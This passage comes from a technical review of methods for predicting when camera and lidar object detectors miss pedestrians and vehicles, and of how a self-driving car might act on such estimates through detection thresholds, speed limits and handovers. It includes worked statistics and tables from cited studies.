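During training, the networks learn to make the lists point the same way when YOLOv8 has found every person in the image and in different directions when it has missed someone. A low score is therefore a sign that YOLOv8 has missed a person. YOLOv8 and DINO stay frozen throughout.

The researchers used this score to accept or reject whole images. They set the threshold to reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all 2,693 test images and 84.5% of the people in the accepted images.

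The gate does not help YOLOv8 find anyone. The detection rate rises because the gate removes images with many misses, so the result is hard to judge without knowing how many images it removed. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report this number, but their figures set a minimum for the number of people in the rejected images. If YOLOv8 finds a share r of those people, then

share of people in rejected images = (0.845 − 0.643) / (0.845 − r)

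The rejected images would have to contain 24% of all the people even if YOLOv8 had found nobody in them (r = 0), and 59% if it had found half. A car that rejected its camera's output that often would need to be able to drive without it.

The images come from COCO, which is not a driving dataset. People in its photographs may appear much larger than a pedestrian 60 m down a road, who covers very few pixels. The test also seems to include only images with people, so it does not show how often the gate would reject an image of an empty road.

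Zimmermann and colleagues' results do not support the claim in their conclusion that the method also reaches 85% person recall on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six of these kinds, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, average recall among accepted images was 34.2%, compared with 29.1% without the gate. On the bad-weather images, which are the most relevant to driving, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4% with the gate.

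### Estimating performance for a whole set of images

The monitors so far judge a single frame or a short window. A fleet operator may want to know how well a detector did over a week of driving in a new city, without paying people to annotate the images. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates mAP for a whole set of unlabelled images from the detector's boxes before and after non-maximum suppression.

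The method calculates two numbers for each image. One, **consistency**, is based on the kept boxes with low scores. For each of these, the method draws a large box around all the candidate boxes that overlap it, then measures how well the two boxes agree in overlap and position. When they agreed strongly, the detector had usually placed the kept box where there was no object.

**Reliability** measures how much of the total weight of candidate boxes belongs to confident detections. Each candidate with score x gets the weight

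w(x) = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5)))

so a confident candidate counts for almost 1 and a doubtful one for little more than 0.2. The method adds up the weights of the candidates that overlap a kept box scored above 0.5, then divides by the total weight of all candidates.

In an invented example, a detector keeps two boxes, scored 0.9 and 0.3. The candidates around the second are scored 0.3 and 0.2. If the candidates around the first are scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, reliability is 0.84. If they are scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, reliability drops to 0.74. The kept boxes have the same scores in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from the scores of boxes that the software normally deletes.

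The last step is a linear regression:

estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ · average consistency + w₂ · average reliability

Yoo and colleagues fitted the regression to copies of annotated datasets altered with, for example, fog, snow, blur or noise, then tested it on a dataset they had left out. The regression learns how the scores relate to performance so, unlike summing scores to estimate recall, it does not require calibrated scores.

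The table shows the average error in percentage points of mAP, over four detectors and two ways of altering the images.

| Method | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 9.27 | 6.03 |
| Summary of the highest class scores | 7.74 | 7.44 |
| Stability of boxes when parts of the network are switched off | 6.94 | 6.22 |
| Consistency and reliability | 5.03 | 3.60 |

The boxes and scores together clearly predict performance better than average confidence does. But the study doesn't compare the method with a constant prediction, which would have done almost as well for cars. A revised version of the paper lists each detector's true mAP on each of the ten car datasets. Predicting the mAP on each dataset as the average of the other nine gives an error of about 5.2 points. The method's own error, which the revised version reduces to 4.61 points, is only modestly lower. However,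 a constant could not respond to a sudden change in the weather, and these tests used the datasets in their original condition.

The estimates were least accurate on the images where the detector performed worst, which is where a warning would matter most. In the revised version, the error averaged 13 points on the 10% of images with the lowest mAP. A separate regression for very low mAP reduced this to 5.6 points, but an operator would have to know that performance was very poor before choosing it.

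A method can be accurate for a set of images and still be inaccurate for any one frame, because averaging removes most of the scatter. If a method is typically off by 25 percentage points in a single frame, with independent and unbiased errors, it is off by only about 25 / √250 = 1.6 points over 250 frames. Such a method could compare the detector's performance in two cities, but it wouldn't help a car decide whether to brake. Yoo and colleagues found that their estimates became stable above about 150 test images. A car would probably need many more video frames than that, because consecutive frames resemble each other.

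The method also needs overlapping candidates, so it does not suit newer detectors that output one box per object directly. An object without a candidate box changes neither consistency nor reliability.

In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) alter an image in several ways, run the detector on each copy and measure how well the boxes overlap across copies. They report over 90% agreement between this score and F1 and two other accuracy measures on KITTI and a set of everyday photographs. The method should reveal objects that the detector finds in some copies but not in others. But if the detector misses a pedestrian in every copy, the remaining boxes can still overlap perfectly.

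### Internal signals or input conditions?

Internal features have been more accurate than image-only features in direct comparisons, but nobody has yet fully tested input conditions against them. In the per-frame study by Rahman and colleagues, internal features beat both sets of image-only features in all eight combinations of dataset and backbone. Their AUROC was 0.015 to 0.19 higher than that of the better image-only set. Person recall among accepted images was 69.1% when Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor on DINO's features alone, and 84.5% when they included YOLOv8's features.

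These image-only features are not named conditions such as fog or blur. They may describe a scene better than a few weather labels would, or they may leave out what matters to a detector. Becker and colleagues did use a named condition, brightness, in the model described earlier, which was a baseline for their method based on internal features. But brightness alone describes little of a scene. A full test would also give the condition-based model visibility, blur and traffic density, and would use the same frames and target for both models.

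Internal features can contain information about the input conditions, because fog and darkness change a network's activations. They can also contain information about particular objects that the input conditions lack, such as a response to a half-hidden cyclist that was too weak to produce a box. In principle, internal features should therefore predict misses in a single frame better than input conditions do, at least on data similar to the training data.

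For planning a trip, input conditions have the same advantage over internal features as they have over scores. Internal features may give a few seconds' warning at most. The lidar monitor built by Yatbaz and colleagues still had an AUROC of 0.668 when predicting misses 2.5 seconds ahead, though persistent misses may again explain part of this result.

Conditions also give a reason that people can act on. An operator who sees "Fog at night, expected detection rate 57%" can slow down or wait for the fog to clear. Layer Feature Attention shows which stage of the network mattered, and Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction outputs an angle, but an operator can't tell from either what is wrong. Still, a reason is of little use if the warning is unreliable, and the fuzzy-rule monitor that explained its warnings flagged only 4% of the images in which the detector missed an object.

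Computing requirements vary more within each approach than between them. Layer Feature Attention has 1.8 million parameters and runs in under a millisecond. The window monitor by Rahman and colleagues takes 3.3 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 28 for the detector, and uses about a fifth as much memory. Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction also has to run DINO, which has 86 million parameters. Its developers expect significant overhead but have not measured the delay. Reading a weather record takes almost no computation, while recognising fog from the camera image may need a separate network. Internal monitors also require access to the detector's activations, which a company that buys a closed detector may not have.

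The risk that the monitor and the detector fail together is the hardest to assess. If dense fog completely hides a pedestrian, neither the detector's features nor DINO's contain any information about the pedestrian. As with the detector that scores empty space, a monitor could learn that such scenes are dangerous only from annotated examples of them.

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their score to give a warning by default. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, so an image that confuses the networks should get a low score. But the gate accepted some sketches, and YOLOv8 found only 29.5% of the people in them.

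Input conditions can come from separate equipment. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a rain sensor, which keeps working when the camera lens is dirty. Much of this independence is lost if the conditions come from the same camera image that the detector uses. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* points out a drawback of independence, which is that a monitor that doesn't use the detector's internal features has difficulty predicting that detector's particular weaknesses. If a faulty software update made the detector worse at finding cyclists in clear weather, a rain sensor would not detect the change, but a monitor of internal features might.

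## What can a vehicle do with an estimated detection rate?

A vehicle that expects its detector to miss more objects than usual can lower the score threshold so that the detector reports more boxes, drive more slowly, or leave automated mode. A lower threshold adds false alarms, driving slowly makes the trip longer, and leaving automated mode ends the trip or hands the driving to a human. The right choice depends on how many misses the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. An average detection rate is a poor guide to whether misses are tolerable, because a detector may miss the same object in frame after frame.

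### Lowering the score threshold

Suppose an engineer wants the detector to miss at most 20% of objects in fog. Conformal risk control, a general statistical method that Taylor and colleagues applied to YOLOv8x, can be used to set the confidence threshold. It picks the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate on annotated foggy images below 20% by a margin. The margin is needed because the measured rate is only an estimate, so a threshold that just meets the limit on those images may fail on new ones.

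1. Collect n annotated calibration images from the weather in question.
2. For each candidate threshold, compute the miss rate in every image and take the mean, R.
3. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ budget

With 100 images and a budget of 20%, R must be at most 0.192, because (100 × 0.192 + 1) / 101 = 0.20. The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. Its effect is small here but matters for strict budgets. A 1% budget requires at least 99 images, and with exactly 99, the detector must find every object in all of them.

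The method guarantees that the expected miss rate in a new image is within the budget if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images. Roughly, this means that the new image is no more likely to be hard than any of the others. The guarantee is about an average, so the detector could find everything in four images and nothing in the fifth. It applies to the miss rate averaged over images, not the pooled rate.

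Taylor and colleagues tested the method on 889 photographs from DAWN, a collection of real traffic scenes in fog, rain, snow and sand. They split the images into calibration and test halves in 200 ways. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, where it exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of the splits. Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in all four, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

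Limiting misses at night produced many more false alarms. On BDD100K, the clear-day threshold had missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds calibrated on night images brought misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At ten images a second, 117 per image is more than a thousand false boxes every second. A tracker could discard many that appear in only one frame, but it might also discard real objects that the detector finds only intermittently.

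The threshold has to be very low partly because 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001. If 18% have no box, a 20% miss budget lets the detector lose only two more objects in every hundred, so it has to keep nearly every correct box, however low the score. No threshold can meet a miss budget smaller than the share of objects that have no box.

The vehicle also has to identify the current weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate this from the camera image alone, but their estimators did not isolate fog, the condition in which the single threshold had failed. If the weather is uncertain, the vehicle could use the lowest of the thresholds for the plausible kinds of weather. This would keep the average miss rate within the allowed limit in each of them, but it would also cause more false alarms.

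The assumption of exchangeability is harder to satisfy. Weather lasts for minutes or hours, and the fog outside may be denser than any in the calibration set. Taylor and colleagues split each DAWN weather type at random, so their calibration and test images were alike by design. Their results show that the method works when the assumption holds, but not that a threshold calibrated on one set of foggy photographs will work in another city's fog.

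### Putting a price on a miss

With a fixed miss budget, the user has no say in the number of false alarms. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose a rule in which the user sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and discarding it costs λp. The vehicle should keep the box when

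1 − p ≤ λp, which is the same as p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm (λ = 10), the vehicle keeps every box that is at least 9.1% likely to be real. With λ = 100, it keeps every box above about 1%. Taylor and colleagues calculate that maximising F1 corresponds to a λ of about 1.8, so an engineer who picks the threshold with the best F1, as developers commonly do, treats a missed pedestrian as less than twice as bad as a false alarm.

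The rule needs an accurate p. Taylor and colleagues estimate it with a set of decision trees that use each box's score, size, position and overlap with other boxes, along with some of YOLOv8x's internal outputs. They trained the trees on 21,831 BDD100K frames. On other BDD100K frames, the probabilities were off by 0.11 percentage points on average. In DAWN fog they were too low. Among boxes rated about 9.1% likely to be real, 17% were real, so a vehicle using the rule there would discard boxes worth keeping.

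Weather labels did little to help balance misses against false alarms. When Taylor and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of weather to minimise the combined penalty for both errors, the penalty was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. A likely explanation is that a box with a given score is about as likely to be correct in rain as in clear weather, even though the detector misses more objects in rain. An estimate of the detection rate is therefore useful for holding the miss rate steady, but not necessarily for balancing the two kinds of error.

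However, a fixed λ does not limit how many people the vehicle misses, and it would miss more of them on a dark street. Taylor and colleagues plan to use conformal risk control to find the smallest λ that keeps misses within a set limit in each condition, and to use that value whenever it is higher than the user's. They have not yet fully evaluated this rule.

### Driving more slowly

A detector that misses distant objects in the rain may still find near ones, so a vehicle can compensate by driving slowly enough to stop within the distance at which the detector still finds them. *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis (Guo, 2025), proposes testing whether a vehicle is still within its operational design domain by checking that its braking distance is shorter than its detection distance.

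Guo measured detection distance by placing a red car on straight simulated roads at 5 m intervals up to 120 m. The table shows the average over fog, rain and wet roads, by day, under cloud and at night.

| Detector and test location | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyday photographs | 42 m | 36 m |
| Trained on simulated bad weather, tested in new towns | 54 m | 51 m |
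| Trained on simulated bad weather, tested in the training towns | 65 m | 60 m |

At the lower threshold, the detection distance is 11 m shorter in a new town than in the training towns, so a speed limit based on the training towns would be too high. The distance could also fall below 20 m on very wet or rainy nights, which the averages don't show. Surprisingly, moderate fog by day or under cloud increased the detection distance of the detector trained on bad weather. Guo suggests that light fog made the car stand out from the background, but it would be unwise to rely on this effect in real fog.

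*Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,231 real camera images from a test track in Virginia that can produce artificial rain. The images show a red car and a pedestrian dummy at distances from 4 to 250 m. For each image, the paper multiplies the confidence score of the detector's top box by the box's IoU with the object. It then models how the average and spread of this product change with distance.

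The Perception Characteristics Distance is the farthest distance at which the product has at least a chosen probability of exceeding a chosen value, for example at least a 50% chance of exceeding 0.5. The table gives this distance averaged over many choices of probability and value, for three of the five detectors.

| Detector | Car, clear day | Car, rainy day | Car, rainy night | Pedestrian, clear day | Pedestrian, rainy night |
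|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 m | 57.2 m | 3.8 m | 25.3 m | 4.6 m |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 m | 86.6 m | 29.6 m | 22.4 m | 14.1 m |
| GLIP | 60.2 m | 42.6 m | 37.3 m | 27.4 m | 24.2 m |

For cars, Deformable DETR had the longest distance of the five detectors on a clear day and the shortest on a rainy night, and GLIP had the reverse. The dataset has no images of a clear night, so the loss from darkness alone can't be measured. The amount of rain is also uncertain, since the paper gives 64 mm per hour in one place and 20 and 40 mm per hour in another.

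A stopping-distance formula turns these distances into speeds. A vehicle travelling at speed v that waits t seconds before braking stops after

d = v·t + v² / (2μg)

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction between tyres and road. Guo uses μ = 0.60 for a dry road and 0.40 for a rainy one. With an assumed delay of half a second, Grounding DINO's distances give these maximum speeds.

| Object ahead | Clear day, dry road | Rainy night, wet road |
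|---|---|---|
| Car | 109 km/h | 48 km/h |
| Pedestrian | 49 km/h | 31 km/h |

Most of the reduction for the car comes from the shorter detection distance. If the road were dry on that rainy night, the limit would still be only 57 km/h.

These speeds illustrate the method and are not safe limits. Jiang and colleagues' distance is based on the product of a box's confidence score and its IoU, not on a detection rate. A box with a score of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.8 has a product of 0.48, which is below the limit of 0.5, even though most planners would use the box. The distances are too short in this respect, but they may be too long in others. The definition takes the farthest distance that qualifies, even if closer ones fail, and the dummy wore a plastic poncho that made it easier to see.

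It would be better to base a speed limit on the distance within which the detection rate, at the threshold in use, stays above a required level. That distance should be measured for the hardest object to detect that the vehicle must stop for, which in this table is the pedestrian.

Slowing down also gives the detector more chances to find an object. If the detector processes ten frames a second, a vehicle covers 10 m in about 7 frames at 50 km/h and about 14 frames at 25 km/h. If the detector has a 30% chance of finding a pedestrian in each frame and the misses are independent, it has an 8% chance of missing the pedestrian in all 7 frames and a 0.7% chance of missing the pedestrian in all 14. If the misses are not independent, the benefit can be much smaller.

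### Leaving automated mode

When the expected detection rate is too low even for slow driving, the vehicle can ask a human to take over, or it can pull over and stop. Both options carry risks. Guo points out that passengers may be unable or unwilling to take control, and that future vehicles may have no driver's seat. A car that stops at the roadside can obstruct traffic and be hit from behind.

Handovers are also slow, so a warning that changes from frame to frame is useless for triggering one. The route-based system described earlier switched between offering and denying autonomy about once every metre. At ten frames a second, even a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of good frames would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Salvi and colleagues warn that such alarms would lead to frequent takeover requests.

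Handing over to a human driver is better suited to conditions that change slowly, such as forecast fog, which also give an operator time to arrange for a driver. On the road, two limits would prevent constant switching between automated and human driving. For example, the vehicle could request a handover when the expected detection rate drops below 60% and offer to drive again only when it rises above 70%.

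### Consecutive misses

Whether a given detection rate is good enough depends on what the vehicle does after a miss. Most vehicles have a tracker, a program that keeps a record of objects detected in earlier frames, so a single miss rarely matters. Salvi and colleagues analyse a scenario in which a car has stopped in the road ahead. Their tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

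If the detector finds the car in 90% of frames and misses are independent, the chance of nine misses in a row is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

| Detection rate | Nine misses in a row | Fourteen misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 0.7 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 512 | 1 in 16,000 |

(These are the odds for one particular run of frames. An approach with many frames has more opportunities for such a run.)

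Now suppose the detector never finds 1% of stopped cars, perhaps because they have an unusual shape or dirt on the lens hides them. It finds the others in 90.9% of frames. The average detection rate is still 90%, but the chance of nine consecutive misses is now at least one in a hundred, ten million times higher. Waiting for more frames does not help, because the chance of fourteen consecutive misses is also at least one in a hundred. The tracker does not help either, because it can only retain objects that the detector has found at least once.

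Salvi and colleagues' safety calculation avoids the assumption of independence by taking the worst case, in which every missed car leads to a crash. They assume that a vehicle driving at 40 km/h meets a stopped car every 500 m. At ten frames a second, the chance of meeting one is 0.0022 per frame. They multiply this by a miss rate of 0.232 to get an upper limit of 0.00051 crashes per frame. That limit allows up to 18 crashes an hour, so it is too loose to show that the vehicle is safe.

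A useful estimate lies between these extremes. To find it, engineers would need to record complete approaches to many stopped cars and count how often the detector misses a car fourteen times in a row. Two detectors with the same average detection rate could produce very different counts.

The same problem arises when engineers work backwards from a safety target to a required detection rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs during taxiing. The target is to miss a sign on fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The system uses 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6.

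If misses are independent, the number of misses in the 12 images follows a binomial distribution. The system fails when there are at least 7, so

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where m is the miss rate per image. The target is just met at m = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 0.5 in 10,000. A detection rate of 90% per image would therefore be enough for a system that has to be right 99.98% of the time.

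This result also depends on misses being independent from image to image. If the detector missed 1% of signs in every image of them, for instance because they were faded, the system would fail on at least 100 in 10,000 signs, fifty times the target. To meet the target, the detector could persistently miss no more than about 1 sign in 5,000, and a requirement on the miss rate per image does not ensure this. Pai estimates that checking the per-image requirement would take about 26,400 independent test images.

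### Weighting objects by danger

An average detection rate also treats all objects as equally important. Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, measure the detection rate separately for three groups of objects:

- imminent risk: the object and the vehicle will collide if both keep their speed and direction
- potential risk: they could collide if they accelerated, braked or swerved as hard as possible (up to 7.5 m/s²)
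- no risk: all other objects

The calculation covers only the time the vehicle needs to stop, which is about two seconds at 50 km/h. To find potential collisions, it draws a circle around the position that each object would reach at constant velocity. The radius after t seconds is ½ · 7.5 · t², so the circle covers everywhere the object could be. An object is a potential risk if its circle and the vehicle's circle come close enough that the object and the vehicle could touch.

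In 24 driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, 952 of 27,973 annotated objects were a potential risk, and none were an imminent risk. A detector that missed all 952 but found every other object would still have a detection rate of 96.6%.

The ranking can also change which detector looks best. When Bansal and colleagues gave their detectors smaller images, the overall detection rate changed more than the rate for objects at potential risk. Smaller images mainly make distant objects harder to find, and distant objects are rarely dangerous within the next two seconds. The smallest images took less than half as long to process as the largest, so a fast detector with a lower overall detection rate may be a reasonable choice for emergency braking.

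Bansal and colleagues use their own matching rule, so their rates are not comparable with other published rates. They count an object as found if the reported boxes cover at least 80% of it, regardless of class. One large box around two pedestrians therefore counts as finding both, which makes sense for braking. But a box around the whole image would count as finding every object in it, so the measure is only meaningful alongside precision.

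Another option is a single weighted rate:

weighted detection rate = Σ wᵢ · foundᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where foundᵢ is 1 or 0 and wᵢ is the danger that object i poses. Suppose a street has nine parked cars with a weight of 0.1 each and one pedestrian stepping into the road with a weight of 1. If the detector finds the cars but misses the pedestrian, the ordinary rate is 0.9 and the weighted rate is 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.47. The result depends on weights that someone has to choose, and separate groups avoid this problem.

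An engineer can fit the regression models described earlier only to dangerous objects, or give these objects more weight. λ can also depend on danger, so that the vehicle keeps a box in its path if the box is at least 1% likely to be real, but requires 30% for a box well away from the road. The main obstacle is a lack of data. If a dataset has no objects at imminent risk, the detection rate for that group is 0/0, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that researchers will need synthetic scenes to measure it.

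### Testing whether a monitor makes driving safer

Any rule that slows or stops a vehicle when the expected detection rate is low is a runtime monitor, and its false alarms slow or stop the vehicle unnecessarily. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced the three measures that Salvi and colleagues later used: safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. Salvi and colleagues calculated them by counting images, but researchers can also calculate them from accidents and driving time by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor.

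Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to compare the two ways of counting. In their scenario, a pedestrian suddenly walks out between parked cars, and the vehicle brakes if YOLOv5 detects someone in its path. They ran it 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and noise. The monitor stopped the vehicle when image contrast fell too low or when bounding boxes appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

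| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good on individual frames, as it caught about three quarters of those with an error and flagged only about 9% of the others. But it prevented only roughly 4 out of 8 accidents, and 80% of the driving time was lost.

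The two results are compatible. Most detection errors do not cause an accident, so catching them makes little difference to safety. False alarms in 9% of good frames are also far too many for a vehicle that stops at every alarm. The 80% is partly due to the test's design, because the first alarm ended the run and the vehicle could not start again. A monitor that only slowed the vehicle for a few seconds would have disrupted the drive much less.

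False alarms can also make a system less safe. In another test, Guerin and colleagues studied a monitor that rejects landing sites for a drone in an emergency. If it rejects every site, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is. In some images, the monitor rejected good sites and the drone landed somewhere worse, so the safety gain was negative. A false alarm that makes a car brake sharply on a motorway or stop on the hard shoulder creates a similar danger, and a fair test has to count any resulting accidents.

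None of these studies ran such a test on a vehicle that adjusts its speed to an expected detection rate. Because any vehicle that drives more slowly will have fewer accidents, the test should compare this vehicle with one that has the same average journey time but slows down at random or always drives slightly slower than normal. If the vehicle using the estimate has no fewer accidents, the estimate adds no safety benefit beyond that of slower driving.

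### Carrying a target over to new conditions

Thresholds, speed limits and handover rules are all based on data recorded in particular conditions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tests whether a threshold that meets a target in one condition also meets it in another. The target limits the share of boxes accepted by the vehicle that are wrong, averaged over frames. That share is one minus precision, not the miss rate, but the same question arises for misses.

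Patel and Jung used groups of four lidar detectors on KITTI and nuScenes. They measured the uncertainty of a box by the detectors' disagreement about it or their lack of confidence in it, and the vehicle rejected boxes above an uncertainty threshold. They chose the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and applied it unchanged in another, such as rain. They then used a statistical test to determine whether the target held, did not hold, or could not be judged because there were too few data.

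When every frame was treated as independent, 168 of 240 tests were conclusive. Thresholds chosen to limit wrong boxes to 10% for near objects often failed for far ones, and those chosen in clear weather often failed in rain. In one example, the share of wrong boxes rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. The AUROC for separating correct boxes from wrong ones barely changed (0.844 and 0.856), so an engineer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

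Some thresholds met a stricter 1% limit on false alarms in the new condition, but they kept at most 29% of the correct boxes. A vehicle can meet a limit on false alarms by ignoring most of the cars around it, so it also needs a limit on misses.

Frames from the same drive are not independent, however. When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence as one unit, only 5 of the 240 tests gave a clear verdict. They derive the smallest number of independent units that could show that a limit is met, even if no unit contains an error:

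n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − limit)

Here δ is the accepted chance of wrongly concluding that the limit is met. With δ = 2.5%, a limit of 10% requires at least 36 sequences, a limit of 1% requires 368, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,688. The nuScenes test data contained only 9 to 12 rainy sequences, too few for even the 10% limit.

The formula applies to any average of values between 0 and 1, so it also applies to miss rates. Showing that a detector misses at most 20% of objects in fog would take at least 17 foggy drives with no misses. Real detectors miss objects, so the number would be higher. If the true miss rate averaged 15% and varied between drives with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 60 drives would give only an even chance of showing that the detector meets the 20% limit. An engineer would need that many drives for each condition in which the vehicle relies on the limit.
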